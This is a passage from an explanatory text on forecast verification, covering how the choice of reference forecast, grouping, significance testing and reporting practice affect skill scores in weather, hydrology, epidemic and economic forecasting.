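The single ratio and the grouped average both give 0 for the unforecastable islands, apart from sampling noise. They can differ when some islands are more variable than others. With β = 3, the local climatology's Brier score is about 0.02 on the first island and 0.19 on the second. If the forecasts have a skill of 0 on the first island and 0.6 on the second, the single ratio gives 0.54 and the grouped average gives 0.30.

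For the ETS, Hamill and Juras likewise calculate a score for each group and average the scores, weighted by group size. They tested this on real forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day, made one to two days ahead, for the contiguous United States in January and February from 1979 to 2003. A single table of hits and misses for the whole country gave an ETS of about 0.415, although the score at most individual grid points was much lower. When they sorted the grid points into six groups by how often such rain falls there, the average for the same forecasts was about 0.28.

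Grouping needs a lot of data. If an event happens on 1% of days and a group contains 100 days, there is a 37% chance that the event never happens in that group. The climatology estimated from those days then forecasts zero probability with no error, so the group's skill score is undefined. Hamill and Juras also warn that group averages may be sensitive to outliers, and that estimating each group's climate from the scored observations makes the climatology look too accurate.

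For these reasons, the single ratio with a local reference is usually the better main figure to report, with each group's skill listed beside it. The grouped average is better when every group is large and the evaluator wants to weight them by size. Another remedy is to change the event to "warmer than the local median", which is equally common everywhere. Like the moving thresholds discussed earlier, this changes the question, and Hamill and Juras note that the new question may not be the one the researcher wanted to answer.

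### How much each subset contributes

When an evaluator uses the single ratio, it helps to know which parts of the record determine the result. Richling, Grieger and Rust, in *Decomposition of skill scores for conditional verification*, split the total into contributions from subsets:

$$S = \sum_i \frac{N_i}{N} \times \frac{E^{\text{ref}}_i}{E^{\text{ref}}} \times S_i$$

For each subset $i$, the three factors are its share of the forecasts, the ratio of the reference's average error in that subset to its average error overall, and the model's skill in that subset. In the two-period example, the first period contributes 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.40 and the second contributes 0.5 × 0.4 × (−1) = −0.20, for a total of 0.20.

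Richling and colleagues illustrate the formula with an invented 60-year record in two equal halves.

| Skill in the first half | Skill in the second half | Total skill if the reference's errors are 0.26 and 2.70 | Total skill if they are 0.26 and 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

When the reference's errors are ten times larger in the second half, halving the model's errors in the first half barely changes the total score. A developer who wanted to raise it would have to reduce the model's errors in the second half.

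A fixed reference creates this imbalance in any series with a trend. In the earlier series with a trend of 0.1 per step, a fixed mean of 30 values has an average squared error of 5.1 over the first ten steps after its window and 10.1 over the next ten. The second ten steps therefore get two thirds of the weight. A trailing mean has a constant lag, so it weights all steps equally.

Richling and colleagues also applied the formula to a German decadal forecast system, scoring its predictions of temperature over part of the North Atlantic two to five years ahead. They grouped the forecasts by the phase of the Atlantic Multidecadal Oscillation, a slow natural swing in North Atlantic temperatures. Compared with an older, lower-resolution version, the system had a total skill of about 0. Its skill was −0.55 for forecasts that started in a warm phase and −0.2 for those that started in a cold phase,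 but the two phases lowered the total by similar amounts. The older version's error in warm phases was only half its usual size, so the score of −0.55 exaggerates how much worse the new version was in those phases.

The weights in the decomposition are positive and add up to 1, so the total skill always lies between that of the best and worst subsets. This is not always true of the NSE used in hydrology. *The divide and measure nonconformity* (Klotz, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) describes a river simulation with an NSE of 0.77 over one stretch, 0.75 over a stretch with a flood, and 0.80 over both together. This happens because the NSE recalculates the mean flow for each stretch, and the joint mean fits neither of them well. The NSE of a whole record can therefore be higher than that of every part, though it can never be lower than that of the worst part.

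Klotz and colleagues suggest using the same denominator for every part of the record, such as the variance in the training period. For a river in a dry region, this made the yearly scores vary less and the overall score fall within their range. With a time-varying reference, the denominator can differ between parts, and the total skill still lies between the lowest and highest scores of the parts as long as each reference forecast stays the same however the evaluator divides the record.

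### The zero-skill check

Hamill and Juras end by recommending that, before scoring a model, researchers check that a climatological forecast scores zero, as it should. On the islands, this check would have given 0.47 and revealed the problem.

To check the score, the evaluator runs a simple forecast through the same program as if it were a model, with the same grouping and averaging. This forecast should include everything the evaluator has decided not to credit, such as the local season and trend. But it must not be a copy of the reference, because a copy would score 0 even if the reference were badly wrong. One option is to estimate the simple forecast from other data.

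Another option is to score random ensembles drawn from the local climate, as Hamill and Juras did. An ensemble of $n$ random draws has an expected Brier skill of $-1/n$ against the exact climatology, which is −0.01 for 100 members and −0.10 for ten. A score well above this means the reference is too weak, perhaps because it mixes climates or lags behind a trend. A score well below it suggests the reference was computed partly from the outcomes being forecast, as a centred mean is.

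### Testing the error differences

A positive skill score may be due to chance. To check, the evaluator calculates the difference $d_t$ between the reference's error and the model's error for each forecast, then tests whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would explain.

Working with differences is better than checking whether the two forecasts' separate confidence intervals overlap, as Jolliffe and Ebert explain in *How do I know whether one forecast system performs significantly better*. Forecasts tend to fail on the same days, and taking differences cancels much of this shared variation. If the two sets of errors have the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of their difference is less than half what it would be if they were independent.

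The standard test is the Diebold–Mariano test. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), which compares forecasts of Canadian inflation and unemployment, gives the usual formula for forecasts $h$ steps ahead:

$$DM = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\left(\hat{\gamma}_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat{\gamma}_k\right)/n}}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average of the $n$ differences, $\hat{\gamma}_0$ is their variance, and $\hat{\gamma}_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ steps apart. The covariances matter because forecasts with long lead times overlap. Two 12-month forecasts issued a month apart share 11 months of unforeseen events, so their errors will be similar. A test statistic beyond about ±2 is significant at the 5% level.

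For small samples, *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* also multiplies the statistic by $\sqrt{(n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n)/n}$. With 60 monthly forecasts made 12 months ahead, this factor reduces the statistic by about a fifth.

A result that is not significant does not show that two forecasts are equally good. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compares neural networks with persistence on 966 days of US stock-index data. Persistence had the smaller average error, but the differences were not significant (test statistics of 1.35 and 1.15). The paper concludes that the data could not reveal a difference, not that the networks matched persistence.

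### Resampling blocks and counting wins

The block bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of the skill score. Richling and colleagues drew five-year blocks at random from their record, with repeats allowed, until they had a new record of the same length. They calculated the skill score for 1,000 such records and called the skill significant if 0 lay outside the middle 95% of the results. Drawing whole blocks preserves the similarity between neighbouring years.

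When blocks of dates are resampled, each date must keep its own outcome, model forecast and reference forecast. Recalculating a trailing mean after shuffling the blocks would average values from unrelated years. If the evaluation covers many places, each draw should include all places for the chosen dates, because neighbouring places share the same weather.

DelSole and Tippett's *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks* proposes a test that needs only counting. The evaluator starts at zero, adds 1 whenever the model is closer to the outcome than the reference, and subtracts 1 whenever it is further away. If the forecasts are equally good and the comparisons are independent, the total after $N$ comparisons stays within about $\pm 2\sqrt{N}$ in 95% of cases. After 100 comparisons the limit is about 20, or 60 wins and 40 losses. Risbey and colleagues use the same principle to compare El Niño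 forecasts with coin tosses.

A plot of the running total also shows when the skill changed. DelSole and Tippett compared climate models on forecasts of El Niño temperatures about two and a half months ahead. For one American model, the slope changed clearly around 2000, probably because of satellite data that the forecasting centre had started using in October 1998. A linear regression on past temperatures did significantly better than all the climate models except two Canadian ones.

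Counting wins ignores the size of the errors, which can matter a great deal when the reference is persistence. Suppose persistence is wrong by 1 on 80 calm days and by 10 on 20 days with sudden changes, while a model is wrong by 2 every day. The model loses 80 of the 100 comparisons, so the total falls to −60, far outside the limit, but the model's squared-error skill is 1 − 4/20.8 = 0.81. If users worry mainly about sudden changes, the count favours the wrong forecast.

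### Models that contain the reference

Many statistical models include the reference as a special case. For example, a model that forecasts stock returns from the dividend yield becomes the historical mean if the yield's coefficient is zero. If the yield has no predictive value, the estimated coefficient will still differ slightly from zero by chance, which adds noise to the forecasts. The larger model should therefore have a slightly higher error than the reference, and an ordinary test is biased against the larger model.

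Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, correct for this noise. If $\hat{y}_1$ is the reference forecast and $\hat{y}_2$ the model's, they replace the error difference with

$$f_t = (y_t - \hat{y}_{1,t})^2 - \left[(y_t - \hat{y}_{2,t})^2 - (\hat{y}_{1,t} - \hat{y}_{2,t})^2\right]$$

and test whether its average is greater than zero. The test is one-sided, with critical values of 1.282 at the 10% level and 1.645 at the 5% level. In 48 sets of simulations in which the extra predictors were useless, the test at the 10% level found a false improvement in about 8% of cases. The uncorrected test did so in less than 1%, so it would also miss many real improvements.

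The correction can make a test significant even when the model's skill is negative. If the reference has a mean squared error of 1.00, the model has 1.01, and the average squared gap between their forecasts is 0.03, the adjusted difference is 1.00 − (1.01 − 0.03) = 0.02. If that difference is significant, it is evidence that the extra predictors contain some information, but the reference forecasts were still more accurate. The evaluator should report the unadjusted skill score of −0.01 along with the test.

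### Few independent samples

Drift undermines all these tests because a reference that lags behind a series is wrong in the same direction for years, so the error differences come in long runs of similar values. If successive differences have a correlation of $\rho$ that decays geometrically with lag, $n$ differences estimate the mean about as precisely as $n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$ independent ones.

Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, simulated the effect on the Diebold–Mariano test. They compared the historical mean with a forecast that followed a slowly varying part of the series but had a constant bias. The table gives the share of tests significant at the 5% level with 50 observations and one common variance estimator.

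| Correlation between successive values of the slow part | Forecasts equally good | Forecasts differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 48% |
| 0.8 | 12% | 9% |
| 0.95 | 38% | 34% |

In the last two rows, the test slightly more often found a difference that did not exist. Other ways of estimating the variance changed the numbers but did not solve the problem.

The same thing happens with real data. Coroneo and Iacone forecast euro-area inflation from its latest value and compared the result with a ten-year rolling average over 44 quarters. One quarter ahead, the mean squared errors were 0.135 and 0.970, which gives a skill of 0.86. But successive error differences had a correlation of 0.85, so the 44 quarters held about as much information as four independent ones, and whether the difference was significant depended on how they estimated the variance. The bootstrap also becomes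 unreliable when the dependence is strong relative to the length of the record.

It can therefore be harder to show that a model beats a poor reference than a good one, which is a practical reason to use a reference that follows the drift closely. If a better reference lowered the correlation between successive differences from 0.85 to 0.3, the same 44 quarters would be equivalent to about 24 independent ones.

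Even a long record may contain only one independent sample for some questions. In the town from the rain example, thousands of days can show whether a forecaster is well calibrated before and after the change. But the record contains only one change, so a forecaster who predicted it has been right once. Evidence that a forecaster can predict such changes has to come from other towns or from earlier changes in the same town.

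## Choosing references in advance and reporting several

An evaluator with several fair references can still pick the one that gives the model the highest skill score. In the earlier series with a steady trend, a forecaster who knew the trend had a skill of 0.71 against a trailing mean of 30 values and 0.22 against a trailing mean of 6. Both references use only past data, so reporting only the 0.71 breaks no rule about leakage.

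### Ten references for the same epidemic forecasts

In *Mind the Baseline*, Stapper and Funk (2025) measured how much this choice matters by scoring forecasts submitted to the COVID-19 and influenza hubs against ten simple references. The share of influenza models that beat the reference ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on which one they used. Against the hub's own baseline, which is persistence with a spread, the counts by Mathis and colleagues correspond to 26% in 2021–22 and 67% in 2022–23, so changing the reference can affect this share more than changing the season.

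Their software package, *R Interface to ForecastBaselines.jl*, contains ten models, presumably the same ten.

| Model | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Constant | The latest value |
| Marginal | The mean of the latest values, or of all past values |
| Kernel density | A smoothed distribution of past values |
| Similar dates | The average for matching dates in earlier seasons |
| Polynomial trend | A line or curve fitted to the series |
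| Increase–decrease–stable | A value that depends on whether the last few observations rose, fell or stayed level |
| ARMA | A weighted mix of recent values and recent errors |
| INARCH | A whole-number count that depends on recent counts |
| ETS | An exponentially weighted mean, with an optional trend and season |
| STL | Season and trend, estimated separately |

The user can also add a spread by resampling past errors, simulating from the fitted model, or assuming a standard distribution. The data can stay as counts or be converted to logarithms or square roots. That makes up to 10 × 3 × 3 = 90 references before the user sets a window length.

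Stapper and Funk set out criteria for a suitable reference, and none of the ten references met them all. The well-calibrated references were not necessarily the accurate ones. For instance, a calibrated normal forecast has an expected CRPS of 0.564 times its standard deviation, so a climatology with a standard deviation of 3 would score 1.69. A sharper reference with a standard deviation of 0.5, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, would be overconfident but would score 0.61, and lower scores are better. An evaluator who insisted on calibration would choose the climatology, and many poor models would beat it.

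The choice of reference also reordered the models, in some cases substantially. The order can change when some teams skip weeks, because each model's error is then divided by the reference's error on a different set of forecasts. If every team forecast every week, the denominator would be the same for all models and their order would not change. In the next example, calm weeks and wave weeks are equally common, and the team behind model B forecasts only during waves.

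| | Error in calm weeks | Error in wave weeks | Skill against persistence | Skill against the extended trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 4 | 40 | 0 | −0.57 |
| Extended trend | 8 | 20 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Model A | 4 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Model B | none | 18 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Model B ranks first against persistence, and model A ranks first against the extended trend. An evaluator can rank the two models better without a reference, by comparing their errors directly on the wave weeks, where B's error is 18 and A's is 20.

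Epidemic forecasters knew about the problem before anyone measured it this way. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, which covers 32 countries, lists the choice of reference among its limitations because the right reference for an epidemic is not obvious.

For rare diseases, even a crude forecast can be hard to beat as a reference. Keyel and Kilpatrick, in *Better null models for assessing predictive accuracy of disease models*, tried ten references for human cases of West Nile virus, because many studies use only the overall mean. One of the strong references was a forecast of zero cases everywhere. Suppose 95 of 100 counties have no cases and the other five have two each. Forecasting zero for every county gives a mean absolute error of 0.10, and forecasting the mean of 0.1 gives 0.19. A model with an error of 0.12 then has a skill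 of 0.37 against the mean and −0.20 against zero. With squared errors, the two references nearly tie, at 0.20 for zero and 0.19 for the mean, so the error measure also affects which reference is harder to beat.

### The strongest reference at each lead time

The tests of references for the European Flood Awareness System also showed that no single reference was best for every purpose. The river model run on the latest observed weather was the hardest to beat overall. But when Pappenberger and colleagues analysed each season separately, the best references ran the model on weather observed around the same calendar date in the past 20 years. These also worked well for low flows and for catchments of every size, while simpler weather-driven references were useful for high flows. The researchers recommended that the system use all three kinds routinely. They considered only references that a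 forecasting centre could calculate in near real time, which ruled out running a second, simpler river model across the whole continent.

Tanguy, Harrigan and colleagues (2024), in *Forecast Verification in Operational Hydrological Forecasting*, returned to the same system, whose operators check its forecasts every month at lead times from 6 hours to 10 days. Earlier work had favoured persistence for short lead times and climatology for longer ones. Tanguy and colleagues used the CRPS to examine how the best reference at each lead time, out of persistence, climatology and the previous day's forecast, depends on the catchment.

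They wanted a "headline score", one number that tracks the system's progress over the years. The previous day's forecast seems a poor reference for this, because it improves whenever the system does. If both errors halve over ten years, the skill stays the same.

For a stationary series, the strongest reference at each lead time is easy to calculate. Suppose the correlation between values is 0.8 at one day, 0.8² at two days and so on, and that a model's errors, in units of the variance, are those in the second column.

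| Lead time | Model's error | Skill against persistence | Skill against climatology | Skill against the mix of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 days | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 3 days | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| 5 days | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 10 days | 1.02 | 0.43 | −0.02 | −0.03 |

A developer who reports skill only against persistence can present a model as skilful at every lead time and best at ten days, when its forecasts are slightly worse than the historical average. Reporting skill only against climatology doubles the apparent skill at one day. *The impact of using persistence as a reference on forecast skill* (Mittermaier, 2007) used simplified scenarios to show that persistence is harder to beat than a random forecast, but at ten days in this example persistence is the weakest reference in the table. The mix is the hardest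 to beat at every lead time, and Murphy's rule of using the most accurate naive method would select it.

### Maps of good and bad models

The same thing happens across places. Hydrologists often map a model's NSE to see where the model works. Coderre, Knoben and colleagues (2026) point out in *The impact of benchmark selection on spatial patterns of model evaluation metrics* that scoring against the mean flow produces strong spatial patterns. An example with two invented rivers shows that some of the pattern can come from the rivers rather than the model.

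| | Snow-fed river | Rain-fed river |
|---|---|---|
| NSE of the model | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| NSE of the calendar-day mean | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| NSE of delayed and smoothed rainfall | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Model's skill against the calendar-day mean | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Model's skill against the rainfall benchmark | 0.83 | 0.33 |

On an NSE map, the model looks much better on the snow-fed river. A map based on calendar-day means would reverse that ranking, and one based on rainfall would restore it. If each river is scored against the benchmark that is harder to beat there, the skills are 0.40 and 0.33, so the model adds about as much on both rivers.

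Knoben's 2024 proposal to compare river models with a set of simple benchmarks makes this kind of map possible. The comparison of the US National Water Model with 17 references takes the same approach.

### The dispute over machine-learning forecasters

Researchers who build neural networks for time series disagree about how much of the reported progress is real. *What Matters in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) describes a loop in which new evidence quickly undermines one positive result after another. Part of the problem is that a new network usually differs from its rivals in many seemingly small choices besides the one its developers advertise. The position paper *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* argues that these choices can affect accuracy more than the network's main layers do.

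A network's accuracy can depend on whether it uses the same parameters for every series or also learns some for each one. Suppose a network forecasts the electricity use of two households from the weather alone. One household uses about 10 kilowatt-hours a day and the other about 30, so the network forecasts about 20 for both and is wrong by about 10. A second network with one learned constant per household removes this error, whatever its other layers do. A trailing mean for each household also removes it, without any training. If the developers had scored both networks against that mean, they would have seen that the gain came from knowing each household's level.

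These two papers mainly compare networks. The effect of a stronger simple reference is clearer in the simulated epidemics of *ForecastBench-Sim*, where 12 fewer AI models beat the SIR forecast than beat the climatological one. The SIR forecast used no information that the AI models lacked, because the description they were given named the equations and included all the inputs: 5,000 people, about six contacts a day, the chance of infection per contact, and an average infectious period of ten days. If that chance is 3%, each early case infects about 6 × 0.03 × 10 = 1.8 others, and the equations imply that about 73% of people eventually catch the disease. The SIR forecast is also a single number with no allowance for uncertainty, which is a handicap under a score based on the CRPS.

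The same benchmark includes questions that reveal a fact, such as a vaccination campaign, and ask for a new forecast. The reference does not use the fact, so a model can beat it either by using the fact well or by making a better forecast without it, and one score cannot distinguish these cases. In the strategy game FreeCiv, someone who knew the true probabilities but ignored the revealed facts would have scored 0.015, better than every model (lower is better), so the facts hardly mattered there compared with the models' other errors.

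In the vaccinated epidemics, the reference scored 2.86, better than the 5.37 scored by the true distribution of outcomes without vaccination. It did better only because it drew on other simulated worlds, some of which had smaller epidemics that happened to resemble the vaccinated ones. Comparing each model with its own forecast for the unvaccinated case was more useful, and 22 of 23 models improved on that forecast when given the vaccination information. An evaluator who wants to know what one piece of information added can use the model's forecast made without that information as a second reference.

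Some developers now include stronger references from the start. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) uses three automatic statistical methods: ARIMA, exponential smoothing and the Theta method, which splits a series into parts and extrapolates them. At each issue time, the software fits all three to weekly hospital admissions from May 2020 up to that date and produces the 23 quantiles the forecast hubs use. The software also selects the form of the ARIMA and smoothing models, so the developers have little opportunity to weaken them by hand. All three run without a seasonal component, so they would be less suitable for a disease with a regular winter peak.

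### Writing the reference down before scoring

The evaluator should choose the references before scoring any model, and record enough detail that a stranger could reproduce them. For daily temperature forecasts at one station, the record might look like this:

| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evaluation period | 2016 to 2025 |
| Main reference | Mean of the same date and seven days either side, over the latest 15 years |
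| Second varying reference | Damped persistence around that mean |
| Fixed reference | The 1981–2010 normal |
| Data | One named dataset, as it stood on each issue date |
| Latest usable observation | The day before the forecast |
| Settings | Window and damping chosen from hindcasts for 1991 to 2015 |
| Score | Mean squared error at each lead time, divided once |
| Missing observations | Use the last available value |

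The 1991–2020 normal would not be a fair reference because it includes five of the scored years. The 15-year window comes from trying, say, 5, 10, 15 and 30 years on the earlier hindcasts and keeping the length with the smallest error. It then stays fixed, even if 10 years works better in the evaluation period.

The evaluator should also use earlier data to decide which reference is strongest at each lead time. Choosing the reference from the same errors that are being scored makes it look too strong. If three references are equally accurate and their measured errors vary independently by about 5% by chance, the lowest measured error will be about 4% too low on average. A model with a true skill of 0.30 would then appear to have a skill of about 0.27. This mistake understates the model's skill, so it is less serious than picking the weakest reference.

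A developer who can pick the reference after seeing the results also has more chances of a lucky one. Suppose a model is as accurate as each of ten references, and the developer runs a one-sided test at the 5% level against each. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" improvement would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real tests share the same model and outcomes, so the chance is lower, but still above 5%. Claiming that the model beats all ten is much safer, because if at least one reference is as accurate as the model or more accurate, the model will pass all ten tests at most 5% of the time.

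For hindcasts, writing the plan down gives only partial protection, because the evaluator already knows how the series turned out, for example that the climate warmed after 1975 or that a pandemic began in 2020. Registering real forecasts before the outcomes exist protects better. *Can we create a `race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026), a set of proposals for forecasts aimed at small farmers, recommends doing so on a public archive such as Zenodo, so that others can check the skill afterwards. Because firms selling forecasts have a financial reason to pick an easy comparison, the paper also calls for comparing against climatology or persistence and against leading open-source models, and suggests adding the best forecast that farmers can already get free.

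Plans also need room for changes. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* compared the models with three simple references of varying complexity, but only one, which repeats the past week's number, had been specified in advance. Adding a reference later does no harm if the evaluator labels it as an addition and still reports the original. The study also repeated the whole evaluation with a second source of case and death counts, and the overall results held up. A reference can also fail unexpectedly, as the COVID-19 hub's baseline did when it repeated backlogs of old deaths. The evaluator can then correct it and publish scores against both versions.

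Publishing the reference forecasts, not just a description of them, lets others find such failures. The COVID-19 hub makes this easy because its baseline is one of the forecast models it evaluates, as Cramer and colleagues describe. Archived forecasts also let later researchers try references that the original evaluators did not consider, which is how Stapper and Funk could compare ten references. *Baselines_Application_Data* (Stapper, 2025) contains the code and data-processing scripts for their comparison.

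### The cost of many references

Reporting skill scores against many references lets a developer put the highest in the abstract and a critic quote the lowest. Studies with different sets of references are also hard to compare. A single agreed reference would avoid both problems, and the forecast hubs show that one can work well for comparing models within a season.

But skill scores against a single reference are less comparable than they appear. The influenza baseline's average WIS on log counts was 0.40 in one season and 0.59 in the next, so a model that scored 0.40 in both would have gone from a skill of 0 to 0.32 without improving. Readers need the average errors to see this, and can also use them to calculate skill against any other reference scored on the same forecasts.

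Because of these drawbacks, the set should be small. Three references are usually enough: a fixed one, the strongest simple forecast at each lead time, and the forecast that users already have. The evaluator should name one of them in advance as the main reference and use it in the abstract. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, a 2020 set of guidelines, also recommends justifying the choice. If a published model has already clearly improved on the simple ones, the guidelines recommend comparing with that model, although a new disease may not have one.

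### Questions for a reader

Someone judging a published skill score can ask:

1. What did the reference forecast know about the season, the trend and the latest observations?
2. Could anyone have issued it at the time, with the data as they then stood?
3. Did the evaluators choose the reference and its window before they scored the model?
4. Is there a stronger simple forecast at this lead time?
5. How does the score change against a second reference, such as a fixed one if the first varies?
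6. Did the evaluators average the errors before dividing, over the same forecasts for the model and the reference?
7. Does the result depend on one season, one region or one sudden change?
8. Can readers get the average errors and the reference forecasts themselves?
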